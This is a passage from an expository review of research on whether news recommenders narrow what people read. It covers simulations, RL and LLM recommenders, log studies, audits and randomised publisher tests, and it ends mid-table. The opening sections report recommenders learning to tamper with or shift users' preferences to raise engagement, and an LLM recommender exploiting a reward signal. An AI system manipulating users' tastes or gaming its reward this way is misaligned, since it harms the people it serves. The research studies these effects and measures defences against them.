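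Even in the simulation, tampering brought little benefit. A simple method that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then always recommended the most successful one earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because the system learned to tamper every time they retrained it, even though a harmless strategy would have done almost as well. The result could equally mean that a publisher would lose little reward by using the simpler method.

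The usual diversity measures could also miss tampering. The left-wing user saw articles from all three sources over the 30 recommendations, so a count of viewpoints would show a varied feed. The narrowing would appear only if the first half were compared with the second, and even that comparison wouldn't show that the earlier variety had made the user more partisan.

### Measuring the shift in tastes

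*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses how a system that maximises long-term engagement can gain by steering people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Some tastes may be easier to satisfy because there is more content for them or because people who hold them choose more predictably.

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' tastes are points on a circle and start out close together. Users with tastes at either of two points on the circle choose more predictably, so they are easier to keep engaged. Users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at each step, with one trained by reinforcement learning. They asked how much users would have valued the same content with their original tastes,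 or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by moving users to the same point on the circle, where they enjoyed content they would not have valued before. The short-sighted recommender had a weaker version of the same effect. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by 30%, to below even the short-sighted recommender's level.

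A publisher can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. A penalised system trained on this model's predictions still scored far better on the two taste-based measures than an unpenalised one. But the users were simulated, and the researchers say they designed the set-up so that the system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They also note that nobody has measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

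Such measurement is difficult. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system's predictions improve, it may have learned about its users, its users may have changed, or it may have trained them to behave in ways that suit its goal. Measurement is even harder for outside researchers because most large platforms keep their recommenders secret, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes. The same paper argues that avoiding reinforcement learning isn't a complete solution, because repeatedly retraining and adjusting a click predictor and keeping whichever version earns the most can also select for long-term influence.

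There is also no agreed standard for an acceptable shift. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) explores the goal of keeping preferences stable. Under that goal, a news reader's new interest in local politics would be a failure. Carroll and colleagues instead use random recommendations as the comparison, which allows tastes to change but treats a random feed as natural, though few readers would choose one. To tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, a publisher would need to know what tastes people want to have, which a 2022 paper's title calls "meta-preferences".

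### Putting variety into the list

Designers can also build diversity into the learner. In *Diversity-Promoting Deep Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Recommendation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) present a system called D²RL, which does this with a determinantal point process, a formula that gives a higher probability to sets of items that are both relevant and different from one another.

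For two articles with relevance weights $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a cosine similarity of *s*, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Identical articles have an *s* of 1, so the probability is zero however relevant they are. For larger sets, the formula uses the determinant of a table of all the weights and similarities, hence the name.

D²RL calculates each weight from a relevance score *r* as $q=e^{\alpha r}$, with $\alpha=\beta/(1-\beta)$. The designer sets β between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives relevance more influence. Suppose two football articles each have a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.9, while a politics article has a relevance of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1 to both. With β at 0.5, a mixed pair of one football article and the politics article is 3.5 times as probable as the two football articles. The football pair becomes more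 probable once β exceeds about 0.8, and at 0.9 it is 7 times as probable as the mixed pair.

D²RL learns with two neural networks, an arrangement known as actor-critic. The actor takes the user's recent choices and outputs a list of numbers representing their current tastes. Multiplying these by an item's features gives its relevance score, and the determinantal process then picks a set of five items. The critic estimates the long-term reward of the actor's decision, and training adjusts the actor's output to raise that estimate. Clicks are the only reward. Variety comes from how D²RL assembles the list, so it doesn't depend on whether users reward it with clicks.

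Liu and colleagues tested D²RL on film ratings. On the larger of two datasets, it was more accurate and more diverse than all four comparison methods in every round. On the smaller one, its diversity was similar to theirs and its accuracy was sometimes worse. The researchers also ran both datasets through a simulator, where D²RL beat a diversifying bandit by 52% and 76% on accuracy and by 93% and 157% on diversity. But the simulated users were more likely to respond to films that differed from those they had already chosen, and this novelty counted for half of their decision on average. So the simulation shows that D²RL can serve people who like variety, but it doesn't show that real users will respond to it.

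### Putting variety into the reward

Another option is to reward the system directly for varied lists. *D2RLIR* (Baghi, Motehayeri and colleagues, 2021) calculates the reward by multiplying the list's intra-list distance (ILD) by its average rating and subtracting a constant. A list with an ILD of 0.4 and an average rating of 4 scores 1.6 before the subtraction, while one with an ILD of 0.6 and an average rating of 3 scores 1.8. The system would learn to produce the second list even though users rate its items lower. It would also learn any flawed strategies that ILD rewards, such as filling a list with near-duplicates from opposite extremes.

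Adding the goals together is more common. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations* (2025) mentions a system that combines separate rewards for accuracy, diversity and novelty. Someone then has to choose how much weight each reward gets, because the system can't learn this from clicks.

### Recommenders built on language models

Many recent systems use a language model that generates recommendations one item at a time, as it would generate the words of a sentence. Engineers first train the model to imitate past choices, then improve it with reinforcement learning. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model produce several recommendations for the same user, scores them, and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

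This kind of training tends to concentrate a model's output, because the way to maximise average reward is to always give the answer with the highest score. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best compromise is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the original model's probability of recommending *a*, *r*(*a*) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the β in D²RL). Say the original model recommends sport 60% of the time and politics 40%, with click rates of 10% and 8%. With a β of 0.1, sport rises to 65%. At 0.01 it reaches 92%, and at 0.001 politics practically disappears.

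The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tested a language model that could solve database problems in five styles. After training with GRPO and the usual penalty, the model gave most of its answers in one style. That penalty is high for answers the original model would rarely have given, but fairly low for dropping some of its styles. Reversing the penalty, so that it became very high for dropping a style, preserved much more variety.

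Recommenders show a similar tendency, often towards popular items. *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning was unstable and prone to collapse, and counters this by giving extra reward for unpopular items that are hard to find. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of items, one the user chose and one they did not. *SPRec* (2024) shows mathematically that this method is biased towards popular items. As the penalty for departing from the original model approaches zero, the ideal solution recommends only the most popular items.

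In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) traced one cause of such a collapse. They trained a small language model on Amazon purchases and rewarded it with a score from an older recommender that predicts what each user will like. In one set-up for beauty products, the number of different items ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837, while accuracy barely changed. For sports goods, it fell from 840 to 169. Across four set-ups, the fall ranged from 36% to 80%.

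The older recommender put 3,407 different items in first place when it ranked the beauty products directly, so it was not itself the problem. But its scores combine an item's average appeal with its appeal to a particular user, and the language model learned mainly from the average. Training on the averages alone left 32 different items in first place for beauty products. Subtracting each item's average from its score raised that number to 1,830, with slightly lower accuracy, and the same correction brought the number for sports goods back up to 699.

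Suppose, for example, that a bestseller scores 8.5 for a user and 8 on average, while a niche product scores 5 for that user and 3 on average. The bestseller has the higher raw score, but the correction subtracts each product's average, which puts the niche product ahead by 2 to 0.5. With news, the correction would lower the reward for a story that appeals to everyone, and an editor might not want that on election day. Li and colleagues measured variety across the audience, so their results don't show whether each user's own list became narrower.

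They also found that collapse isn't inevitable. Rewarding the language model for predicting the user's actual next purchase raised the number of beauty products ranked first to 1,659, but slightly lowered the number of sports goods, to 788.

In an offline test at Netflix, reinforcement learning made recommendations more varied without any reward for diversity. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce an entire homepage, row by row. One version learned the value of each film or row separately. In the reinforcement learning version, a second model predicted the user's total response to the page, and the system trained on that prediction. The pages probably became more varied because a reward for the whole page can reflect how little a fifth crime series adds to the first four, while a separate score for each item does not. However, Netflix's successful live trial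 used the version without reinforcement learning.

A live test on another commercial platform gave a similar result. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that limits what GRPO learns from cases where the predicted reward seems unreliable. In a trial from 24 to 31 March, users saw and clicked on items from a larger number of detailed product or content categories than with the existing recommender. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it compared the new system with the platform's existing one and because the number of categories also tends to rise when people see or click more items.

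Some language-model recommenders include diversity in the reward. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) represents each item by a code whose first part corresponds to a broad category, and rewards the model when its suggestions differ in that first part. This encourages a wider range of categories, but if sports articles all shared the same first part, the reward wouldn't distinguish five articles on different sports from five on the same match.

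The closest successor to DRN in news comes from Microsoft. In *Learning User Interests via Reasoning and Distillation for Cross-Domain News Recommendation*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write search queries based on a person's searches, browsing and news clicks. The system then uses these queries to find articles. One of the model's five rewards is the average cosine distance between the queries, which discourages repetition. Another depends on how many of the person's main interests the queries cover, which protects minor interests in much the same way as calibration.

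In the offline tests, rewarding diversity also improved accuracy. The system placed 27.1% of the relevant articles in its top ten with all five rewards, 17.9% without the diversity reward, and 11.5% without the reward for covering a person's interests. Repeated queries take up places that could go to another interest, so the right amount of variety makes a list more accurate.

In a seven-day live trial, Zhu and colleagues added articles found by a smaller version of the model to those from the existing system. CTR rose by 0.22% and the number of daily users by 0.95%, with a rise of 4.38% among people with little reading history on the site. They didn't report how varied the articles were. The diversity reward applied only to the queries, and the existing system still chose which articles each reader saw, so more varied queries may not have led to more varied news.

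## Evidence from stored logs and browsing histories

Simulated readers behave as their designers decide, so using records of real articles and real reading involves less guesswork. Researchers have used these records to compare algorithms on the same news, to check what Google News shows different accounts, and to follow readers for up to five years. But each set of records lacks some information needed to tell whether an algorithm narrowed anyone's range of news.

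### One newspaper, seven ways to recommend

The best-known offline comparison, *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, uses articles from de Volkskrant, a Dutch quality newspaper. For each of 1,000 articles published in one week of September 2016, Möller, Trilling and colleagues worked out which three articles from a pool of 21,973 each of seven methods would have recommended alongside it.

Three of the seven methods were editors' choice, popularity and a random draw. The other four were algorithms. Two used only the article on the page, and two used the reading histories of 500 randomly chosen readers. In each pair, one algorithm matched articles by content and the other used collaborative filtering.

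The differences were small. The random draw was among the most diverse, as expected, while the editors often picked articles from the same section of the newspaper. Collaborative filtering had the least topic diversity of any method when it used only the current article, because people who read one story about a subject tend to read others about it. When it matched readers on everything they had read, it was the most diverse algorithm, and on entropy measures it beat even the random draw. A random draw can score lower because it roughly matches the pool's mix of sections and so favours the largest ones.

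Möller and colleagues conclude that the algorithms' recommendations were as diverse as the editors' choices and that personalisation did not reduce diversity. This finding is narrower than people often assume, because most of the scores measure how far a recommended article is from the one on the page. If someone who reads mostly about football opens a story about pensions and the software recommends three football reports, all three are far from the pensions story and so count as diverse. This measure favours algorithms that use a reader's whole history, because their recommendations are less tied to the current article.

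The editors were also an easy benchmark to match because they were filling a small box beside an article, where readers often want a related story. A front page would have been a harder benchmark. The comparison did not cover viewpoints either, since everything came from one newspaper.

The study by Möller and colleagues was also a single snapshot, with no feedback loop. They noticed that the algorithms gave small categories too little space, and warned that these categories would shrink further if a system kept learning from clicks on its own recommendations. They recommended testing algorithms on live sites for several months.

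### Repeating the recommendations

Wang and colleagues tried to add the feedback loop that stored logs lack. They ran seven neural recommenders on the Microsoft News and Adressa logs for up to about 30 rounds, using simulated clicks in place of readers' later choices. For most of the models, the recommended lists covered fewer topics as the rounds went on. Most of the change came in the first ten rounds, and the number of topics levelled off between rounds 20 and 30.

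| Recommender | Topics in a list of 20, Microsoft News | Topics in a list of 20, Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| NAML | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Hi-Fi Ark | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| TANR | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| NRMS | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| NPA | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| LSTUR | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| DKN | 7.4 | 5.1 |

DKN, which had the most varied lists, uses a database of facts to connect the people, places and organisations in headlines. Wang and colleagues think these connections lead it to a wider range of articles. LSTUR combines a reader's recent clicks with a lasting profile. It ranked second for variety on the Microsoft News data but second from last on Adressa, perhaps because the Adressa data covers only a week, which is too short to build such a profile. Both explanations are plausible but untested, since nobody removed the database or the profile to see whether the variety disappeared.

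Differences between the models also depend on list length. In lists of 100 articles from the Microsoft News data, all seven models covered the same 13 topics but ranked them differently.

Two of the other measures are harder to interpret. The "click repeat rate" is the share of simulated clicks that fall in a category the reader has clicked before. It ended between 93% and 99% on the Microsoft News data, but this doesn't necessarily indicate a severe bubble. The data has only 20 categories, and a reader with dozens of past clicks may already have clicked on articles in all the big ones. If those categories hold 95% of the articles, someone clicking at random would have a repeat rate of 95%. With about 250 subcategories, LSTUR's rate drops from 96% to 64%.

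The subcategory entropy scores can't be right as defined. The entropy of a 20-article list cannot exceed 4.32 bits, the value when every article belongs to a different subcategory, but LSTUR scores 4.42 and DKN 4.68. Wang and colleagues must have calculated entropy differently from the formula they print, so the topic counts are safer to rely on.

They also looked for groups of readers who click on the same articles, and compared the number of links inside each group with the number leading out of it:

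$$\text{openness}=\frac{\text{links out}-\text{links inside}}{\text{links out}+\text{links inside}}$$

Openness fell over the rounds for most models, which Wang and colleagues describe as growing group polarisation. Yet NAML, which had the lowest openness on the Microsoft News data, still ended at 0.15, a score at which about 57% of a group's links lead outside it. The measure also doesn't account for opinions, so a group of cycling fans with very different politics would count as polarised.

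Wang and colleagues tried five ways to reduce the narrowing in NRMS, with uneven results. On the Microsoft News data, giving more weight to long-term interests raised the number of topics the most, from 5.05 to 5.47. On Adressa, the same change added only 0.01.

The larger problem is that the main results include no random, popularity-based or editorial ranking for comparison. If simulated readers tend to click on familiar topics, their histories will narrow however the articles are ranked. Wang and colleagues don't give the rule by which their readers choose, so we can't separate its effect from the recommenders'. The experiment is stronger evidence that the models differ in how much they narrow reading than that any of them narrows a real person's news.

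### What a log leaves out

Offline tests work well for describing a recommender's first list, because researchers can calculate how varied it is from the stored articles alone. They can also give every algorithm the same news, which rarely happens on a live site.

A click log contains no reactions to articles that the old recommender never showed. If a new recommender ranks one of these articles first, researchers can count that as a failure, which penalises the new recommender for differing from the old one. Or they can let it rank only the articles that the old one showed, which limits it to the old one's choices. Both methods favour recommenders that behave like the one that produced the log.

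Without knowing how a reader would react to a recommended list, researchers also can't determine what later lists would contain, since each click changes the reader's profile. They have to simulate the clicks, as Wang and colleagues did. Measurements of language-model recommenders on stored Amazon purchases have the same limit, since they show what a model would recommend but not how shoppers would respond.

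Michiels (2024), in *Methodologies to evaluate recommender systems*, finds that offline tests often have methodological flaws that make their results less valid, and offers software for checking that researchers have implemented an algorithm correctly. A coding mistake could produce a difference in diversity unrelated to the algorithm's design.

### Auditing Google News

Large platforms rarely share their logs, so outsiders audit the platforms instead. In a typical audit, researchers create accounts that simulate users with different interests or political leanings and compare what the platform shows each one.

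Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018) audited Google News in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*. They tested explicit personalisation, in which users state their interests, and implicit personalisation, in which the system infers interests from behaviour. According to Möller and colleagues, the audit measured content diversity by category and source diversity by each outlet's share of the articles. Implicit personalisation had small effects on content diversity, but the audit otherwise found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

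Haim and colleagues did find a general skew in Google News, which gave some outlets more space than their popularity would suggest and gave other heavily visited outlets less. Comparing accounts with each other can miss this kind of narrowing. If one outlet supplies 40% of the articles on every account, its share doesn't differ between them. The researchers could see the skew because they also compared Google's selection with the outlets' audiences. A skew that affects everyone could matter more to the public as a whole than small differences between individuals.

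An audit shows how a system responds to a particular profile, but not how many people have such a profile. An artificial account may have a week of consistent clicks, while a real reader has years of mixed ones and may share a device with a partner. A system that barely reacts to the artificial account could still react strongly to the real reader. It could also do the opposite, since few people click as consistently as an account built to represent one political leaning.

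Accounts can also receive different results for reasons unrelated to their interests. Albert and colleagues describe later audits that varied other features. One sent queries from nineteen locations, and another tested the effects of age and gender on YouTube. They add that audits usually treat a platform as a single unit. An auditor who finds a narrow feed can't tell whether the ranking, the page design, the available articles or a human editor caused it.

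Studies that record what real users see don't need artificial profiles. *Polarization of news diets over time* (Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of Google Search by Robertson and colleagues (2023) that compared the results people saw with the ones they clicked. The clicked results were more partisan, so for these users, at least, the last step towards one-sided news was their own choice. That finding concerns search, though, where people type in what they want, whereas a news feed has to predict it.

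### Following the same people

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether a feed is becoming narrower. Albert and colleagues list 16 of the 40 filter-bubble studies they reviewed as modelling only a single exchange between the user and the system, so those models cannot include a feedback loop.

Nguyen and colleagues (2014) provided an early model for tracking users through stored logs, using data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on users' ratings. They measured how similar films were from the tags users gave them. According to *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018), they found that the recommendations covered a narrower set of films over time.

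Nguyen and colleagues measured both what the site recommended and what people watched, and compared users who followed the recommendations with users who ignored them. The narrowing was slight, and it was weaker among those who followed the recommendations. If the software were the main cause, the narrowing should have been strongest in that group. However, users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may already have been more adventurous.

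A film catalogue changes slowly, but on a news site a fall in variety may simply reflect a change in the news.

*How Should We Measure Filter Bubbles?* uses a regression to address this problem. Michiels and colleagues applied it to two news sites that used collaborative filtering, in what was, as far as they knew, the first long-term observational study of real users on real news sites. They measured the variety of the recommendations, not of the clicks. Albert and colleagues explain that Michiels's team also compared the two sites with each other, and the collaborative recommendations with popularity-based ones.

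A made-up model with four terms shows how this kind of regression works:

$$D_{it}=a_i+b\,w_{it}+c\,P_t+e_{it}$$

Here $D_{it}$ is the effective number of topics in reader *i*'s recommendations in week *t*.

- $a_i$ is the reader's own usual level. Suppose half the readers get five topics and half get three. If the first half leave the site, the average falls from four to three even though nobody's recommendations have changed. Comparing each reader only with themselves removes this false decline.
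- $w_{it}$ is the number of weeks since the reader signed up, and *b* is the change per week. A filter bubble would make *b* negative.
- $P_t$ is the effective number of topics in everything the site published that week, and *c* is how strongly this affects the recommendations.
- $e_{it}$ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

Suppose a reader's recommendations fall from 4.0 topics to 3.6 in eight weeks, while the site's output falls from 5.0 to 4.5 because an election has ended. If *c* is 0.6, the change in output accounts for 0.3 of the fall in recommended topics (0.6 × 0.5), and the remaining 0.1 is attributed to time since sign-up. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 0.4 to time since sign-up, which is four times as much.

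Michiels and colleagues found a small fall in topic variety soon after sign-up, which could mean that the recommender was narrowing people's news. It could also mean that the recommender had no data on new readers, so it began with a broad mix and then adjusted to their interests. Early clicks can also misrepresent those interests. Möller and colleagues imagine someone who joins during a football World Cup and reads only sport for a while, though they care more about economics. That reader's recommendations might narrow for a few weeks and then broaden again.

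The lack of evidence that political variety fell is somewhat reassuring, but a small change could have gone undetected, and two sites cannot represent all news recommenders. The decline in topic variety is real, but the algorithm may only have responded to readers' changing interests. If new readers lose interest in some topics for personal reasons, click on them less and then see less of them, the regression would still count the change as an effect of time since sign-up.

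### Browsing across the whole web

Because one site's log leaves out whatever people read elsewhere, some researchers collect people's browsing across many sites.

*More diverse, more politically varied* compares people in the United Kingdom who go straight to news sites with those who arrive through search engines, social media and aggregators, where an algorithm helps choose what they see. The second group had more diverse news diets, but partisan outlets also featured more prominently in them. These outlets were on both the left and the right, according to the Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news diets*.

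These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms narrow what people read. But the data covers only desktop and laptop use during one month in the spring of 2017. It also compares different people, and those who enjoy variety may use search engines more for that reason, in which case the search engines did not create the variety.

Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, dealt with this by using a statistical method that separates changes within each person from differences between people. They used browsing histories donated by 179 people in the Netherlands, covering about a year. They measured the diversity of outlets and of topics, using differences in meaning between the articles people read.

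| Reader | Month | News visits through search or social media | Outlets visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | January | 10% | 8 |
| Anna | February | 20% | 9 |
| Ben | January | 60% | 4 |
| Ben | February | 70% | 5 |

Anna and Ben each visit one more outlet in the month when they use search and social media more. But Ben uses them far more than Anna and visits fewer outlets. A regression that ignores which person each observation comes from would associate a rise of 10 percentage points in search and social media use with 0.7 fewer outlets, which would suggest that search and social media narrow people's news.

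The standard way to separate the two patterns is to split each person's behaviour into an average and a deviation from it:

$$y_{it}=\alpha+\beta_W(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i)+\beta_B\,\bar{x}_i+u_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here, $y_{it}$ is the number of outlets person *i* visits in month *t*, $x_{it}$ is the share of visits through search or social media, and $\bar{x}_i$ is that person's average share. The within-person effect $\beta_W$ describes how the number of outlets changes when someone's share departs from their own average. The between-person effect $\beta_B$ compares people with different average shares. In the example, $\beta_W$ is 1 extra outlet for every 10 points, and $\beta_B$ is −0.8. The remaining terms are a constant, each person's unexplained difference from the others, and chance variation from month to month.

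Kiddle and colleagues found that, within individuals, reaching news through search, social media and similar routes was associated with more diverse outlets and topics than going directly to news sites. Comparing different people could hide this association because different kinds of people prefer different routes.

They then tested whether the benefit lasted. For outlets, it partly faded as people kept using search and social media. As a hypothetical example, search might at first lead someone to two more outlets a month than direct visits would, but to only 1.5 more a year later. For topics, the trend over time did not depend on how people reached the news.

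The partial loss of outlet diversity is the closest thing to a filter bubble in this data. It is consistent with an algorithm learning which outlets a person clicks on, but it could equally come from people returning to a few outlets they like, as readers did long before algorithms. A crisis could also make someone search more and read more outlets in the same month, and the method would attribute the wider reading to the search engine.

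### Five years of Hungarian news

The news cycle can make a passing change look like a trend. Muise and colleagues (2022) followed American audiences for several years and found that strictly partisan news diets became more common around the 2016 and 2018 elections and then receded. In their review of earlier work, Kmetty and colleagues report that Guess (2021) found a 65% overlap between the online news diets of Democrats and Republicans in 2015, and a 50% overlap during the 2016 presidential election. That drop may reflect the election rather than a lasting separation between the audiences.

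Kmetty and colleagues therefore collected a much longer record by asking Hungarians to donate the activity logs that Google keeps for its account holders. Because these logs already existed, 618 people could supply browsing records going back as far as January 2018, and they could not have changed their behaviour in response to being studied. The researchers then sorted news sites into pro-government, opposition, neutral, and far-right or conspiracy outlets.

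Their main measure is how far each site's audience differs politically from the whole sample:

$$\text{polarisation}=\sum_s v_s\,|g_s-g|$$

The weight $v_s$ is site *s*'s share of all news visits, $g_s$ is the share of its audience that supports the governing party, and *g* is that share in the whole sample. Suppose half the sample supports the government. One site gets 20% of the visits, and 70% of its audience supports the government. The other gets 80% of the visits, and 45% of its audience supports the government. The index is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.08. It would be 0 if both audiences were evenly split.

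Audiences were more divided for political news than for news in general, but only weakly, and the index stayed stable over the five years. The index should have risen if algorithms were steadily pushing Hungarians into separate political camps. Kmetty and colleagues found no clear effect during elections and crises, but they don't take this as proof that nothing changed, because the sample made few news visits in those short periods.

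Political separation is only one kind of narrowing. If every reader switched from politics to football but stayed on the same sites, the index might not change. The logs also miss the places where news recommenders are most likely to operate. They leave out browsing inside mobile apps, and Kmetty and colleagues did not count aggregators as news sites, because a click there usually leads to the original publisher. The data therefore include the visit to the publisher but not the algorithm that prompted it.

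Donors may also be unrepresentative. They came from an online panel that overrepresents city dwellers and educated people, and only 16% of those who started the donation process finished it. Kmetty and colleagues weighted the sample by age, gender, education, region and type of settlement, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a greater willingness to share private data. People with something extreme in their history may be the least willing to share it.

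Even a complete browsing history contains only the pages people opened, not what the sites offered them. A publisher's records of what it showed would fill that gap, but the publisher has to assign algorithms at random to learn what readers would have seen and chosen under a different one.

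## Randomised experiments comparing personalised and edited news

Two experiments in which news publishers assigned homepage rankings at random appear to have contradictory results. Personalisation made readers' clicks less varied at a German news site but more varied at Aftenposten. Differences in what the experiments measured may explain much of the contradiction.

### One slot on a German homepage

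Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020), in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, tested an algorithm on the homepage of a news outlet with over 20 million visitors a month. The homepage lists about 80 articles in a single column, and editors choose the order. From December 2017 to May 2018, everyone saw the editors' first three articles. On randomly chosen visits, the algorithm filled the fourth slot with an article from further down the page, and the others moved down. The fourth slot gets about 3% of the site's clicks.

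The algorithm's goal was a click on that slot. It used a method that Google engineers published in 2010 for Google News, which picks a category first and then an article. Leaving out some detail, each category's score is

$$\text{score}=T\times\frac{N\,\dfrac{r}{a}+G}{N+G}$$

*T* is the category's share of all readers' recent clicks. *N* is the number of past clicks by this reader, *r* is the category's share of them, and *a* is the category's share of everyone's clicks over the same period. The ratio *r*/*a* is above 1 if the reader clicks on the category more than other people do. The constant *G* acts like a number of imaginary clicks, spread across categories in the same way as everyone else's, so a new reader gets whatever is popular, and personal history counts for more as it grows.

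Suppose sport gets 20% of everyone's clicks and politics 40%, while one reader gives 50% to sport and 20% to politics. With *G* at 10, the scores are:

| Reader's past clicks | Sport | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

After 20 clicks, sport has the higher score and gets the slot. It will keep the slot on later visits unless the news or the reader's habits change. Half of this reader's clicks go to other subjects, but the slot never reflects them because the method always picks the top category. The method therefore causes some narrowing within slot 4, although the outlet used hundreds of categories that were much finer than "sport".

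Claussen and colleagues randomised by visit rather than by person, redrawing the condition whenever someone reloaded the homepage or returned after 30 minutes of inactivity. The same person could see both versions many times, so the researchers could compare readers with themselves and detect small effects. But this design makes lasting effects hard to detect. If personalised visits gradually gave someone a stronger taste for sport, that person would also click on more sport during edited visits, and comparing the two kinds of visit would not reveal the change.

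When each reader's visits are compared with one another, personalised visits had about 4% more clicks on slot 4 than edited visits and about 1% more clicks overall. Across all visits, however, the slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when it was personalised. This second comparison should be unbiased because assignment was random. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the within-reader comparison leaves out people who came only once, who made about 7% of the visits, and gives little weight to those who came two or three times. The algorithm had the least data on these readers. The 4% increase is therefore best read as an effect on people who come back.

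In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a revised version of the paper, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) found that the algorithm's performance depended on personal data. Editors did better with readers who had made up to three visits, and the algorithm began to outperform them at about five. At 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks than the editors, and further visits added little. Because of a programming error, the software received no new personal data for the first six days of January 2018, and clicks on the personalised slot fell to 11% below those on the edited one. The algorithm also did worse relative to the editors on days with surprising news. On sport, it fell behind them when Germans won gold medals at the Winter Olympics.

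### How much narrower the clicks became

Claussen and colleagues measured diversity by giving each reader two HHI scores across broad topics such as politics, sport and finance, one for personalised visits and one for edited visits. In the 2020 version, personalisation raised the HHI by 5% for clicks on slot 4 and by 0.5% for clicks on the other slots. The average HHI was about 7,500, on a scale where 10,000 means every click goes to one topic. From that average, a 5% rise reduces the effective number of topics from 1.33 to 1.27, and a 0.5% rise leaves it at about 1.33.

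Claussen and colleagues note that competition authorities worry when a merger adds 200 points to the HHI of a concentrated market. A 5% rise from 7,500 is 375 points. But regulators set the 200-point threshold to assess companies' market power, and it doesn't indicate how much variety a reader needs.

The scores for slot 4 are also based on very few clicks. The slot received about 4.5 million clicks during the experiment and the analysis used 2.4 million scores, so each score had fewer than two clicks on average. Few clicks inflate the HHI, so the high average doesn't mean that most readers cared about little more than one topic. They also hide part of any difference between the two conditions. The table shows what to expect if personalisation raises the underlying concentration of a reader's clicks from 0.50 to 0.60, with 10,000 points written as 1.

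| Clicks per score | Expected HHI, edited | Expected HHI, personalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

The real narrowing in slot 4 may thus be greater than 5%. The same arithmetic weakens a bolder claim in the 2021 version, which reports a 6% rise and finds that it was larger for people with more visits, though each extra visit added less. Claussen and colleagues present this as the first causal evidence that an algorithm leads readers down a "rabbit hole" by reinforcing their preferences over time. But people who visit more also click more, so a constant effect would produce the same curve. The effect may really have grown, because the algorithm relied more on personal data with each visit. Researchers would need to correct the scores for the number of clicks to find out.

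The small change in the other slots is more surprising, because editors chose the order of those articles on every visit. Perhaps someone who opens a football story in slot 4 then looks for more football further down. Still, a 5% change in a slot that gets 3% of the clicks and a 0.5% change in the others amount to a small effect on what people read on the site.

The effect was stronger for people whose reading was already narrow before the experiment. Claussen and colleagues also found that the share of slot-4 clicks going to politics rose more in German states where far-left and far-right parties did well. They treat this as a sign that people with extreme views are more prone to narrowing. This inference is weak, because state election results are poor evidence of any one reader's views, and more politics would broaden the reading of someone who usually reads about football.

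*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), the journal version published in *Management Science*, omits the diversity result from its abstract, although the abstracts of both working papers included it. The new abstract focuses on clicks, which the best combination of editors and algorithm would increase by an estimated maximum of 13%. The 5% and 6% figures come from the working papers.

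### A fifth of the ranking at Aftenposten

Aftenposten personalised much more of its page, but less strongly. Its mobile front page is one long feed. Editors place the first four articles and three or four others, and software fills up to 90% of the rest from a pool that editors choose. Before the test, each article's score was 50% popularity, 25% freshness and 25% recent click-through rate, so everyone got the same order. In the personalised version, those weights fell to 40%, 20% and 20%, and a personal score made up the remaining 20%.

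The personal score came from a collaborative filtering model, which the newspaper retrained every three hours on the previous 21 days of subscribers' reading. If a popular article scores 80 on the old formula and a less popular one scores 65, personal scores of 10 and 90 bring their new totals to 66 and 70, so the less popular article moves ahead. Because personal scores run from 0 to 100, they can overcome a gap of at most 25 points on the old formula.

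The test ran for 34 days from 30 November 2023. Holzleitner and colleagues randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to one of two versions for the whole period, and analysed about 56,000 of them after removing likely bots and other unsuitable records.

| Measure | Unpersonalised | Personalised | Change |
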